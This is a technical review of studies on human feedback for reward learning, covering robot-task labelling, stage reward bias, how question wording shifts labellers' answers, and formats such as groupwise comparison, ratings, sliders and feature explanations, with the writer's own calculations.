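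Judgements of progress can also penalise good behaviour. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ARM*, ask annotators whether the task moved forward, moved backward or stood still between two moments of one run. In one towel-folding run, the robot adjusts an edge before the final fold. Mao and colleagues call the adjustment necessary, but their model classifies it as a step backward, and the estimated progress falls from 86% to 85%. Their weighting can then exclude the adjustment from imitation. A labeller who judged by regret would not object to the adjustment, because it was necessary.

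### How long the labelling takes

Cao and colleagues timed 12 annotators on 100 robot runs. Two reviewers checked whether each set of labels followed the instructions.

| Type of label | Minutes per minute of video | Accepted without revision |
|---|---|---|
| Stage boundaries | 1.1 | 96% |
| Quality of execution | 1.4 | 90% |
| Both | 1.5 | 90% |
| Numerical progress scores | 2.6 | 76% |

In this study, boundaries were the quickest labels to produce. Mao and colleagues divided towel folding into eight stages and found the opposite with five annotators. In an eight-hour shift, one person could mark the stages of 100 samples or label 250 as forward, backward or still. The disagreement may be partly because towel folding had many boundaries, which are hard to locate on soft cloth.

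Mao and colleagues' labels also led to better policies. Plain imitation folded the towel successfully 62.1% of the time, and imitation weighted by SARM succeeded 78.5% of the time. Keeping SARM's weighting rule but using Mao and colleagues' labels and reward model raised success to 92.3%, and modifying the weighting rule as well raised it to 99.4%.

Neither study timed the usual query about two separate clips. At the three to five seconds per pair that Christiano and colleagues reported, comparisons take very roughly 1.3 to 1.5 minutes per minute of video (own calculation). That is close to the times in Cao and colleagues' study, although the tasks were different and simpler. Marking the stage boundaries in a one-minute demonstration gives a value to all 1,800 of its frames, but those values depend on the assumption that progress is worth having. A minute spent on comparisons yields 12 to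 20 answers, each a person's own judgement of which behaviour is better.

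## What human labellers answered to each question

Luan and colleagues acted as the labellers themselves and already knew the tasks well. They answered the comparative query in their Task 1 and judged stages in their Task 2, using different clips for each.

| | Task 1: which is better? | Task 2: same stage? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per robot task | 20 | 50 |
| Clip length | 20 steps, about one second | 50 steps, about two seconds |
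| Source of the pairs | Random pairs of clips from an expert policy | Pairs that STAIR and PEBBLE selected |
| Options | First better, second better, indistinguishable | Same stage, different stages |

The instructions covered opening a door, a drawer and a window, and closing a window. Each described a target behaviour, such as the window that "slides horizontally to a clearly open position with coordinated gripper guidance" for window opening. In Task 1, labellers also had to give a lower priority to any clip in which the arm moved abnormally. The Task 2 instructions omitted this rule and didn't define a stage, so labellers divided each task as they saw fit.

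Luan and colleagues don't report how many of the five of them answered, whether 20 and 50 are totals or per-person counts, or how often two people agreed on the same pair. They didn't train a reward model on either set of answers.

### Later clips won

In Task 1, the labellers tended to prefer whichever clip started later in the run. Luan and colleagues read this as stage reward bias.

The answers may show only that labellers preferred later clips. Luan and colleagues plotted the answers by the time steps at which the two clips began and didn't mark the stages. A labeller who always preferred the clip nearer the end would produce much the same plot, even in a task without stages. For example, when a robot rolls along a straight track, later clips show it closer to its goal.

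A stage reward bias should make the later clip's win rate jump when a pair crosses a stage boundary. Suppose the arm reaches for fifty steps and then slides the window for fifty. Clips that start at steps 10 and 30 both show reaching, while clips that start at steps 30 and 50 show reaching and sliding respectively. The clips in each pair start 20 steps apart, but under this bias the later clip should win far more often in the second pair.

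Twenty answers are too few to find such a jump unless it is very large. With two equally long stages, both clips would come from the same stage in about ten of the twenty random pairs. Even if the labeller preferred the later clip in all ten cross-stage pairs, the difference would be statistically clear only if they preferred it in five or fewer of the ten same-stage pairs (own calculation, Fisher's exact test). Twenty answers are enough to show a general preference for later clips, because a labeller who ignored timing would pick the later clip 15 or more times only about 2% of the time.

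The clips also came from an expert, so hardly any showed a clumsy slide. Proposition 3 requires labellers to prefer a clumsy slide to a good reach, and these labellers had little chance to do so. Their answers therefore suggest that they prefer later behaviour, but give little evidence about whether that preference is strong enough for the proposition.

An expert's decisions have a regret close to 0 in every stage, so a labeller who judged purely by regret would have no reason to prefer later clips. The answers fit partial return better, provided that later stages are worth more. They also fit a labeller who looks only at how each clip ends, and who would prefer an arm resting beside an open window to an arm opening one.

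The expert finished the task within 100 steps, and a 20-step clip could start at any step before the hundredth, so some clips probably showed the task already finished. If the starting points were evenly spread, about 19% of the clips ran past step 100 (own calculation). The instructions described the target behaviour mostly as a finished state, which may have helped these clips win.

### Are cross-stage pairs hard to judge?

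Luan and colleagues object to cross-stage comparisons because people struggle with them and because of stage reward bias. These objections are somewhat at odds, because if labellers nearly always pick the later stage, they don't find the comparison hard. They answer consistently, but a program could have predicted their answers. Task 1 supports the objection about bias and, if anything, counts against the claim that people struggle.

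Luan and colleagues use event segmentation theory, from cognitive science, to support the claim that people struggle. According to this theory, people make sense of a sequence of actions by dividing it into separate events. They cite *Event Perception* by Zacks and colleagues (2007) and *Segmentation in the Perception and Memory of Events* by Kurby and Zacks (2008). They infer that a comparison across an event boundary increases the labeller's cognitive load and so makes the answer more ambiguous.

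That inference needs its own evidence. The theory is about how people divide up one sequence of actions, whereas in a query they see two separate clips and judge which is better. Someone who sees at once that one clip shows reaching and the other shows sliding might find them harder to compare because there is no common standard, or easier because sliding is closer to the goal. Luan and colleagues didn't measure response times, effort or errors in either task, so we can't tell from their human answers which is the case.

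An event boundary can also fall within a single clip instead of between the two clips in a pair. A 50-step clip of an arm that grips the handle and then pulls it may be awkward to judge even when the other clip shows the same two stages. If event boundaries do add to the effort of judging, shorter clips might help as much as better pairing.

The theory is more closely connected to the stage query. If people already see an action as a series of parts, they should find it fairly natural to judge whether two clips show the same part. Their answers will still differ if some people divide the action more finely than others. If the clips are short enough to fit inside a stage, a labeller who sees two equally long stages would say that about half of all random pairs share a stage, while one who sees four would say about a quarter do.

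### Which pairs shared a stage?

In Task 2, the labellers saw pairs from STAIR and PEBBLE in shuffled order and judged more of the STAIR pairs to be from the same stage. Luan and colleagues conclude that STAIR's stages are consistent with human cognition and that its pairs are easier to label.

The result is in the direction the method should produce, but the strength of the evidence depends partly on the number of answers. If labellers judge 40 of 50 pairs to be same-stage, the share is 80%, with a 95% margin of error of about 11 points. If the 50 answers for each task were split equally between the two algorithms, each share is based on only 25 answers and the margin is about 16 points.

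The difference between two shares is more uncertain than either share alone. The table uses invented shares of 80% for STAIR and 60% for PEBBLE (own calculation, treating the answers as independent).

| Answers per algorithm | Difference in points | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | −5 to 45 |
| 50 | 20 | 2 to 38 |
| 200 | 20 | 11 to 29 |

The last row shows what pooling 50 answers per algorithm from each of the four tasks would give. Pooling would make the average difference fairly clear but hide any variation between tasks. If several people judged the same pairs, their answers wouldn't be fully independent, and the true intervals would be wider.

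More answers wouldn't help with the choice of comparison. The share of same-stage pairs depends on which clips an algorithm can choose from as well as on how it chooses. Suppose STAIR's agent has learned to open the window quickly, so that 80% of its stored clips show the window already open. Random pairs of these clips would share a stage at least 64% of the time. If PEBBLE's agent is slower, and its clips are split evenly between reaching and sliding, random pairs would share a stage only 50% of the time. STAIR would then win in Task 2 even if it ignored temporal distance.

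This matters if each algorithm's pairs came from its own training run. As a simple control, Luan and colleagues could draw random pairs from the same store as STAIR's pairs and ask the labellers about both sets.

An algorithm could also get a high share by pairing near-identical clips. If it paired every clip with one starting a single step later, it would score close to 100% on the stage question without representing stages. Those pairs would be almost useless for learning a reward, because no one could say which clip was better. STAIR's pair with two ways of closing a window suggests that it doesn't generally do this, but one pair isn't enough to be sure.

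The claim that temporal distance matches people's idea of a stage also needs testing on pairs that are far apart, which labellers should judge to be from different stages. Task 2 included PEBBLE's pairs, some of which were probably far apart, but Luan and colleagues report the results by algorithm, not by distance. A steady fall in the share of "same stage" answers as distance increased would be much better evidence for the measure.

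### When two clips are too alike

The near-copies point to a problem that the same five researchers, Mu, Luan and colleagues, studied in another paper, on *S-EPOA*, a method presented at the IJCAI conference in 2025. They asked people to compare clips of simulated robots running or walking. They told the labellers that the cheetah, a two-legged running robot, should run as fast as possible. They then checked how often the answers agreed with the true reward.

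They grouped the pairs by the difference in their returns (500, 100 or 10). The smaller the difference, the more often people's answers disagreed with the true reward. An episode in these tasks can earn at most 1,000, so the returns of two-second clips can't differ by 500. That figure is probably the difference between the whole runs the clips came from.

Mu and colleagues also argue that selection by disagreement makes this problem worse. They suppose that several reward models estimate the returns of two clips, with random errors of the same size for every clip. Each model turns the difference between its two estimates into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula. The formula's curve is steepest at a difference of 0, so the same errors change the probability most when the clips are about equally good.

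Suppose the error in the estimated difference has a standard deviation of 1. The variance of the predicted probabilities is then about 0.043 if the true difference is 0, and about 0.005 if it is 3 (own calculation). Selection by disagreement would therefore strongly favour the pair that people find hardest to judge.

Luan and colleagues make the opposite complaint about the same rule, that its pairs are too different. Both complaints can be right, because the argument in S-EPOA assumes equal errors for all clips, but reward models may be much less certain when comparing two stages than when comparing two actions within a stage. Their predicted probabilities can then vary a lot even when the true difference is large.

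The remedies pull in different directions, however. S-EPOA first lets the agent learn a set of skills, which are distinct patterns of behaviour, without any reward. It then estimates the return of each skill and scores a pair by

$$\big(1 + |R(z_0)-R(z_1)|\big)\big(1 + \text{Var}(P)\big)$$

where $z_0$ and $z_1$ are the skills that produced the clips, $R$ is the estimated return of a skill and $\text{Var}(P)$ is the disagreement among the reward models. The program scales both quantities to run from 0 to 1, so a large difference in skill can double a pair's score, as closeness in time can in STAIR.

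Two clips can be close in time and still differ clearly in quality. For example, both may show the arm pulling the window handle, but with a firm grip in one and a slipping gripper in the other. Such a pair avoids both problems, but STAIR's distance does not favour it over two nearly identical pulls. Only the disagreement term might do so.

A hard same-stage pair can require many more answers if a program asks about it repeatedly and takes the majority answer. If labellers are right 90% of the time, three answers bring the chance of a correct majority above 95%. If they are right 60% of the time, it takes about 65 answers (own calculation, assuming independent errors). A same-stage pair can reveal more about which action to take, but that advantage disappears if labellers can hardly see the difference.

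Mu and colleagues built this weakness into a scripted labeller. It answers at random whenever the returns of the two runs behind the clips differ by less than a set fraction of the recent average return. If the average is 500 and the fraction is 0.2, it answers at random for any difference below 100. S-EPOA did better than PEBBLE, RUNE, RIME and one other method on most of the locomotion tasks with this labeller, and also did well on three robot-arm tasks.

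This is closer to human error than the evenly spread 10% errors in the STAIR test, but it is still a rough imitation because whether the labeller answers at random depends on whole runs. If two runs have about the same total reward, the labeller answers at random even when one clip shows a robot falling and the other shows a robot sprinting, which anyone could tell apart. The test's design also favours S-EPOA, which is designed to select the pairs on which this labeller makes no mistakes.

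### Learning from "too similar to compare"

*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the pairs of clips that labellers can't compare. The labeller sees two clips from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour and either chooses one or replies that they are too similar to compare. The reward model learns only from the choices, but a second network learns from both kinds of answer. The second network places each clip at a point in an abstract space, moving two clips apart if the labeller could choose between them and closer together if not.

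A "too similar" answer, like a stage judgement, stays the same if the reward changes sign (own observation). It can help organise clips, but it can't show which are good. Mu and colleagues note a version of this limit: a network trained only on whether clips were distinguishable may put all the ambiguous clips at the same point, because this training doesn't use information about which clip was better.

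They therefore add a second loss that uses the preferences. It takes two answered pairs, pulls the two preferred clips together, pulls the two rejected clips together, and pushes the preferred clips away from the rejected ones. Suppose the clips lie on a line, with the preferred ones at 0.8 and 0.9 and the rejected ones at 0.2 and 0.3. The distances from each preferred clip to the rejected clip of the other pair add up to 1.2, and the distances within the two groups add up to 0.2. Training is meant to increase the difference between these sums, which is 1.0 here.

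The program is then more likely to select new pairs at distances where past answers were mostly clear. Suppose 50% of past pairs at a short distance got clear answers, and 80% at a longer distance. If these are the only two distances and each has the same number of candidates, the formula makes pairs at the longer distance nine times as likely to be chosen (own calculation). From the pairs selected this way, the program picks those on which the reward models' predictions differ most.

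With scripted labellers that skip unclear pairs, CLARIFY had the highest average of the preference-based methods in 17 of 18 comparisons (nine tasks at two skip rates). Mu and colleagues report that it also outperformed earlier methods when real people did the labelling, and that people could distinguish the behaviours in its pairs more clearly.

This approach could go wrong when two clips show different stages. A labeller who can't choose between a reach and a slide may pick "too similar to compare" because it is the only way to decline, even though the clips look nothing alike. CLARIFY would then move reaching and sliding closer together. In STAIR's Task 1, "indistinguishable" could likewise mean either that the clips were similar or that the labeller couldn't choose between them. Also asking whether the clips share a stage would separate the two cases, because an answer of "different stages"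 would rule out similarity.

### Both questions about the same pairs

No labeller in the STAIR study answered both questions about the same pair, so the human evidence doesn't show whether people compare clips more accurately when they see them as belonging to one stage. The S-EPOA results suggest that people might be less accurate in that case, if clips from one stage tend to have more similar returns. But results from running robots are a poor guide to window opening, and Luan and colleagues could still be right that reaching and sliding lack a common standard.

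A direct test would take pairs of clips from a simulator, where the true reward is available. One group of people would judge which clip is better, and a separate group would judge whether the clips share a stage, so that neither answer could influence the other. The researchers could then compare accuracy on same-stage and cross-stage pairs. The two kinds of pairs would need similar differences in return, because otherwise the result could reflect the size of those differences instead of the stages.

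Such a study would need about 100 pairs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 90% to 75% (own calculation). Asking both questions once about each of the 200 pairs would produce 400 answers. At the three to five seconds per query that Christiano and colleagues reported, this would take 20 to 33 minutes of labelling, though a careful study should have several people judge every pair.

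## Experiments that changed the wording of the question

The wording of the question may have encouraged the labellers in the STAIR study to prefer later clips. Luan and colleagues asked which clip was "more beneficial for achieving the task objective", and a clip of the window sliding open fits that description better than a clip of even a very good reach. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured how much wording matters by showing different people the same pairs and changing only the question.

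### The delivery task

In their task, a van drives around a grid one cell at a time. Each move subtracts 1 point on plain road and 2 on brick. A coin adds a point and a roadblock subtracts one. Reaching the destination earns 50 points and hitting a sheep loses 50, and either one ends the episode.

The labellers first learned these rules by driving the van on practice maps. The researchers therefore knew which reward the labellers were supposed to have in mind and could check whether an answer followed partial return or regret.

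Partial return and regret can favour different paths. In an invented example, the destination is six moves away along plain road. One path makes three moves towards it and scores −3. The other makes three moves in the opposite direction, picks up a coin on the last one and scores −2. The coin path has the higher partial return, but it adds six moves to the trip, three out and three back, for one coin. Its regret is therefore 5, while the direct path's regret is 0.

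Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of three questions:

- "Which path do you prefer?" (the plain question)
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (the outcomes question, meant to encourage judging by partial return)
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (the decision question, meant to encourage judging by regret)

They chose the last two by a vote among themselves. One rejected candidate was "Which path is more likely to be taken by an expert?"

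Everyone in the three groups compared the same 50 pairs of paths. Most paths consisted of three random moves, and both paths in a pair started from the same cell. The researchers wanted ten people per question but used nine, because they couldn't find a tenth person who passed the comprehension test for the decision question.

### A small shift towards immediate outcomes

The outcomes question changed people's answers. Partial return correctly predicted 54.8% of answers to the plain question and 65.2% of answers to the outcomes question, a statistically significant difference. The decision question made no clear difference. Regret correctly predicted 69.9% of answers to the plain question and 68.7% of answers to the decision question.

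Regret already predicted people's answers to the plain question fairly well, so their answers may have had little room to move closer to it. Even people who answered the outcomes question took some account of where each path left the van.

The p-value of about 0.02 overstates the evidence for the shift towards partial return, because the test treats each group's more than 400 answers as independent when they came from only nine people. If the answers were independent, the increase of 10.4 points would have a 95% interval of about 4 to 17 points. But some people probably follow partial return more closely than others whatever the question. If their rates vary with a standard deviation of 11 points, the interval widens to about −1.5 to 22 (own calculation).

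The researchers also excluded 33 of the 60 participants, either for scoring low on the comprehension test or for preferring a path that hit a sheep to one that didn't. They excluded people after they had answered their assigned question, so the remaining participants may have differed between groups. The exclusion rate ranged from 50% for the outcomes question to 59% for the decision question.

### What the reward functions learned

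Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then divided each group's answers into training sets of various sizes, learned a reward function from each set and computed the best policy for that function. They called a policy near-optimal if it closed more than 90% of the gap in return between random and perfect driving.

Both new questions produced near-optimal policies more often than the plain question when the fitting formula matched the question (partial return for the outcomes question, regret for the decision question). This is the experiment's most practical result, but the researchers judged it from curves, without a significance test. All the training sets for a question also came from the same nine people, so one unusually careful labeller could improve many of them.

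The improvement for the decision question is particularly hard to explain, because its answers did not agree with regret more often. They may have been more accurate on the few pairs that mattered most for learning, or the improvement may be due to chance.

### Stronger ways to change the answers

In other experiments, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to calculate partial return or regret, or displayed its value beside each path. The table shows how often each quantity predicted the answers in the control group and in the group the researchers tried to influence.

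| Intervention | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| New question only | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a different task | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Number displayed beside each path | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |

For partial return, the new question had less than half the effect of any other intervention. The trained groups also got a new question, such as "which path has the highest score so far?", so their gains don't come from training alone. Displaying the number isn't possible in practice, because it requires the reward function the program is supposed to learn.

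Answers that fit a formula better don't always produce a better reward function. Training people to use partial return raised their agreement with that formula by about 22 points, but the reward functions learned from their answers with the same formula performed comparatively poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to an unknown constant that comparisons of equally long segments can't determine. Results improved when they added 50 artificial answers about pairs in which one path reached the destination early.

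The trained people also rated how much they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who learned to use regret averaged 6.3, and those who learned to use partial return averaged 4.2.

### When chance affects the outcome

In the delivery task, the same move always has the same result, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repeated the wording experiment on a map with tunnels. A van that enters one tunnel comes out of another, chosen at random, at no extra cost. Entering a tunnel is worth the risk far from the destination but not close to it.

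Because of chance, equally good decisions can have better or worse results. Suppose two vans enter the same tunnel from the same cell, and one comes out beside the destination while the other comes out far away. Their regret is equal because they made the same decision. A third quantity, the change in expected return, differs between them. It equals the points collected along the path, plus the best return the van can expect from where it ends up, minus the best return it could have expected at the start.

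Ten people answered each question. The plain question and the decision question stayed the same, and "Which path do you prefer to start with?" replaced the outcomes question. The new question was meant to move people towards the change in expected return.

Neither new question had a significant effect in the intended direction. The change in expected return predicted 67.8% of the answers to the plain question and 69.4% of the answers to the "start with" question. With the decision question, the share of answers that regret predicted fell from 65.9% to 61.2%, although a measure based on the predicted probabilities improved slightly for regret.

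But the "start with" question did move people significantly towards regret, the quantity it was not designed to target. This is a reason to test a question before relying on its apparent meaning. The result needs repeating, because nobody predicted it and the study compared two new questions on two quantities. With four independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 19% (own calculation). The risk may be lower, because the paper's main text gives p < 0.05 for this effect but its appendix gives p < 0.01.

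### Are the answers preferences at all?

If an answer depends on the question, it may not reflect a preference that existed before. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make this argument about the human judgements that developers use to train language models. They distinguish four kinds of answer:

- A non-attitude comes from someone who has no opinion but has to say something.
- A constructed preference is put together on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.
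- A measurement artefact comes from a faulty procedure or a misread task.
- A genuine preference stays much the same over time and across equivalent wordings.

The evidence comes from two collections of ratings on scales up to 100. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated the harmfulness of two requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0, although the requests differed only in phrasing. Across three pairs of equivalent prompts, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

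Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent raters rated harm about 13 points higher on average, and the researchers conclude that inconsistent raters tend to be more lenient. The scale may explain part of this difference, since someone who rates nearly everything at 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

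Ghafouri and colleagues describe the strongest version of the standard view as the claim that better statistical models can handle such answers. A Bradley-Terry model could include a separate reliability for each labeller, for example, or an adjustment for each item. They reply that a program should discard an answer with no preference behind it but may still learn from one that depends on the framing.

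The answers in the delivery task are easier to defend. The three questions differ in meaning, so a consistent person can answer them differently. Someone can truthfully say that the coin path has better immediate outcomes and that the direct path reflects better decision-making. Every group had also learned the same reward, so people probably had something to base their answers on. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest asking about both outcomes and decisions, because each answer can supply information that the other lacks. With a lottery, for example, an answer about outcomes shows that winning is better than losing, and one about decisions shows that buying the ticket was a mistake.

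This defence doesn't cover the plain question. If one person takes "prefer" to mean the better result and another takes it to mean the better decision, both may answer consistently while judging different things. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the same problem with "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Repeating the question wouldn't reveal the difference, because each person would keep their own reading.

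### Could wording weaken the preference for later stages?

The delivery experiments can't show how wording affects the preference for later stages, because both paths in every pair started from the same cell. In Luan and colleagues' Task 1, by contrast, the clips came from different moments of the run.

Asking about decision quality might weaken the preference for later clips if it leads labellers to judge by regret, which doesn't favour a good slide over a good reach. Christiano and colleagues had a similar aim when they told labellers to ignore how far an Atari agent had already advanced. But no one seems to have tested this prediction on clips from different stages, and the decision question had no clear effect in the delivery task. It could have a larger effect in the window task, where people start out preferring later clips.

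Answers to the decision question also depend on what labellers believe about the robot. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is the better decision for a perfect driver, but not for one who might go over the edge. In their study with human labellers, changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. Similarly, someone who expects a robot arm to fumble its grip may see a fast reach as a poor decision.

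### An experiment on wording and stages

A test could use clips of a simulated arm opening a window, with the simulator recording when the arm grips the handle. The clips should come from policies of varying skill, so that some show a good reach and others a clumsy slide. Each clip should stay within one stage and end before the window is fully open, because people might prefer a clip just because it shows the finished task.

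The researchers would randomly assign people to answer either the goal question from Task 1 or "Which clip reflects better decision-making?" Both groups would see the same pairs of clips and the same description of the arm's abilities. The researchers should not label the clips themselves, because they know which result to expect.

The experiment also has to distinguish judging by regret from guessing, because both produce an even split between a good reach and a good slide. The table uses the rewards from the earlier two-stage example. It assumes that people judge by partial return 80% of the time under the goal question and 60% under the decision question, and by regret the rest of the time. The last column shows the result if the decision question left their way of judging unchanged but made them guess 20% of the time (own calculation).

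| Pair and answer | Goal question | Decision question, more judging by regret | Decision question, more guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good reach and good slide: chooses the slide | 89% | 79% | 81% |
| Good reach and clumsy slide: chooses the slide | 79% | 62% | 73% |
| Good and clumsy clip from one stage: chooses the good clip | 88% | 88% | 80% |

The results for two good clips would be almost the same either way. The same-stage pairs would show the difference, because partial return and regret favour the same clip there and only guessing makes the answers worse.

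Forty people per question, each judging 20 pairs of each kind, would give 800 answers for each combination of question and kind of pair. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 88% to 80% requires about 350 independent answers per question, so 800 should be enough even if similarities between each person's answers halve the effective number (own calculation). Repeating ten pairs per person would show how often people change their answers when the question stays the same. At three to five seconds per answer, each person would need about four to six minutes.

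The researchers should then train reward models and agents on each group's answers. A weaker preference for later stages could make the agent perform worse if the answers also no longer indicate that moving to the next stage is worthwhile.

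## Experiments that changed the form of the answer

People in the delivery experiments always chose between two paths, whichever question they were asked. Other researchers have had people sort options into groups, rate one clip at a time, move a slider or give a reason for their choice. Sorting is the closest of these to judging whether two behaviours share a stage, because it also involves deciding which items belong together.

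### Sorting job offers into groups

Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) made an early comparison of formats in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*. They collected 50 responses through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants judged job offers that differed in salary, probation period and the number of days a week they could work from home. They answered on behalf of an invented person whose wishes they had read about, so the researchers knew how good each offer was.

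Each new query added one job offer, and people dealt with it in one of three ways:

- In the pairwise format, they compared it with the best offer so far.
- In the ranking format, they inserted it into an ordered list of all the offers they had seen.
- In the clustering format, they picked one best offer and sorted the others into good and bad.

Participants had one minute for each format and answered about 15 pairwise queries on average, but only 8 to 10 queries in each of the other two formats. The three formats led to offers of similar quality. Most participants found the effort acceptable in every format, though slightly more complained about ranking. Overall, they still liked ranking best and clustering least, although Zintgraf and colleagues had expected clustering to be the easiest and most popular.

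In their simulations, by contrast, ranking and clustering found better options than the same number of pairwise queries. A simulated user doesn't need extra time to rearrange a list, which may explain part of the difference.

Zintgraf and colleagues also asked two traffic experts in Amsterdam to choose among 75 ways of regulating a busy area. Before they were satisfied, the experts answered 22 and 20 pairwise queries, but only 8 and 12 ranking queries. Both preferred ranking, which led them to the same option, while pairwise queries led them to different ones.

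Unlike stages, the groups in the clustering format are ranked. The program counts the best offer as better than every good one, and every good offer as better than every bad one. With one best, two good and four bad offers, it gets 2 + 8 = 10 comparisons. If a labeller sorts seven window clips into reaches and slides, the program gets no comparisons.

The dislike of clustering job offers is weak evidence about stage judgements. Sorting offers means weighing salary against probation, but judging stages only requires recognising what the arm is doing. Offers in the "good" group are also supposed to be about equally good, while two reaches can share a stage even if one is smooth and the other clumsy.

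### Comparing groups of clips

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) later tested a form of grouping on robot behaviour. Ten people who work with reinforcement learning taught a simulated one-legged robot to move forward. After half an hour of training, they used each of two tools for 21 minutes.

One tool showed two clips at a time. The other showed all the clips in a circular chart, where a program had placed similar movements close together. Participants selected two groups from the chart, removed or moved any clip that didn't fit, and chose the better group.

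One such choice produces several preferences. If the groups contain $m$ and $n$ clips, the program draws $\max(m,n)$ pairs, so every clip appears at least once. Groups of six and four clips give six pairs. Kompatscher and colleagues also tried all 24 possible pairs, but the resulting policies often got stuck at mediocre behaviour.

| | Pairwise tool | Groupwise tool |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences in 21 minutes | Baseline | 86.7% more |
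| Preferences that contradicted the true reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average true reward of the trained policy | 648 | 1,043 |

The groupwise tool produced the better policy in seven of the ten sessions. Kompatscher and colleagues don't claim statistical significance. If the tools were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in three (own calculation). Participants rated the groupwise tool as more efficient and more useful, but the pairwise tool as easier to use. One participant who did very well with both tools found the groupwise one more mentally demanding.

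The groupwise tool also let people explore the clips and decide what to compare, so the format wasn't the only difference. A simulation separated the two changes by giving each method the same number of preferences. On a common scale across six tasks, the average reward was 0.58 for pairwise comparison, about 0 for groupwise comparison without exploration, and 0.92 for groupwise comparison with exploration. The difference between 0.92 and 0.58 was not statistically significant.

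Grouping alone therefore made each preference less useful, but it let people give more of them. The simulated user who explored also chose groups by their true rewards, which a real person has to estimate by eye.

Groups that matched the stages of a task would make poor comparisons. Comparing six reaches with four slides, for example, would give six preferences for sliding, and under a strong stage reward bias all six would carry the same information. Kompatscher and colleagues similarly warn that if people only tell a robot that standing is better than lying on the ground, it learns to stand still instead of walking. They recommend adding less obvious comparisons, such as between crawling forward and lying still.

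### Rating one clip at a time

A labeller can also judge a clip without comparing it to anything. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked 20 people to teach simulated robots, once by rating clips "good" or "bad" and once by comparing them. Seven people worked with a cheetah robot, seven with a swimming robot and six with a one-legged robot that had to do a backflip. They had 30 minutes for each format, and the clips lasted one to two seconds.

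People gave about 14.0 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons, because a rating requires watching one clip and a comparison requires two. Participants took longer per clip when rating, at about 4.3 seconds compared with 3.4 seconds when comparing (own calculation).

For the cheetah and the swimmer, agents trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better. White and colleagues also plot the three most successful participants for each robot separately, and ratings have a consistent lead in that group. This is weaker evidence because they selected these participants by their results. Both formats produced a backflip, and the researchers thought the best one from ratings looked more like what they wanted.

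Participants found ratings less demanding and less discouraging than comparisons, but they liked the two formats equally. One person preferred comparisons because they were more challenging.

Two rating classes may not have been the best choice. One of the researchers rated cheetah clips using from two to eight classes, and the agents did better with three to seven than with two or eight. With too many classes, it becomes hard to define each one and use them consistently.

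Ratings put clips from all stages on one scale, which same-stage comparisons can't do. But two rating classes can be too coarse for a task with stages. In the earlier two-stage example, a labeller who calls everything above 5 good will rate both actions in stage A (worth 1 and 3) as bad and both in stage B (worth 6 and 8) as good. The ratings then show that B is worth more, but not which action to take in either stage.

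White and colleagues suggest first using ratings to learn roughly what is good, then using comparisons to refine the result. This would suit the two-stage example well, because ratings would show the relative value of the stages and same-stage comparisons would show the best action within each.

### Showing how much better one option is

An ordinary choice doesn't show how much better the preferred option is. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, gave people a slider with 21 positions, from a strong preference for one robot movement to a strong preference for the other. They compared the slider with a choice of three answers: the first movement, the second or about equal.

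Participants taught a robot how to serve a drink, including which drink to bring, how fast to move and whether to pass over a pan or behind it. Each participant answered ten queries in each format. A first group of 18 people saw random pairs, and a second group of 14 saw pairs that the program predicted would be most informative.

Rewards learned from the slider predicted people's answers to ten further queries better in both groups (p < 0.001). In this main test, these answers also came from a slider, which may have favoured rewards learned in that format. The researchers then showed people the movement that each learned reward ranked highest, and found no significant difference in how well people thought the two movements fitted their preferences.

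Participants found the three-way choice easier than the slider, and they didn't consider the slider significantly more expressive.

People also used the slider imprecisely. Based on pilot trials, Wilde and colleagues assumed random errors with a standard deviation of 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1. Someone who means 0.4 would then set the slider between 0.05 and 0.75 about two thirds of the time (own calculation). The 21 positions therefore give much less information than they would if people used the slider precisely.

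A slider might still help measure the gap between stages, which is slow to learn from choices alone. Different slider positions could distinguish a difference of 5 from one of 8, provided both fit on the scale. In the model that Wilde and colleagues use, people push the slider all the way once the difference passes a certain size, so an answer at the end of the scale gives only a minimum for the difference.

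### Adding a reason to the choice

In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) had ten students compare short simulated drives. In one format, the students only chose the better drive. In the other, they also said which of seven features, such as speed, distance to other cars or position in the lane, was most responsible for their preference. They answered 20 queries in each format and could skip the feature question.

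The program learned a separate reward from each format. Participants then saw the best drive under each reward in ten new traffic situations. They chose the drive based on the richer answers 74% of the time, and also rated those drives higher for safety and efficiency. Both formats used 20 queries, but each richer query contained two questions, so the comparison did not control for time.

Adding the feature question may also have improved people's choices. In a pilot study, the researchers estimated how closely people's choices followed their own reward. When two options differed by 0.5 in reward, the estimates imply that people chose correctly about 94% of the time with the feature question and 69% without it (own calculation). In the main study, participants strongly agreed that the feature question helped them compare (average 6.3 out of 7).

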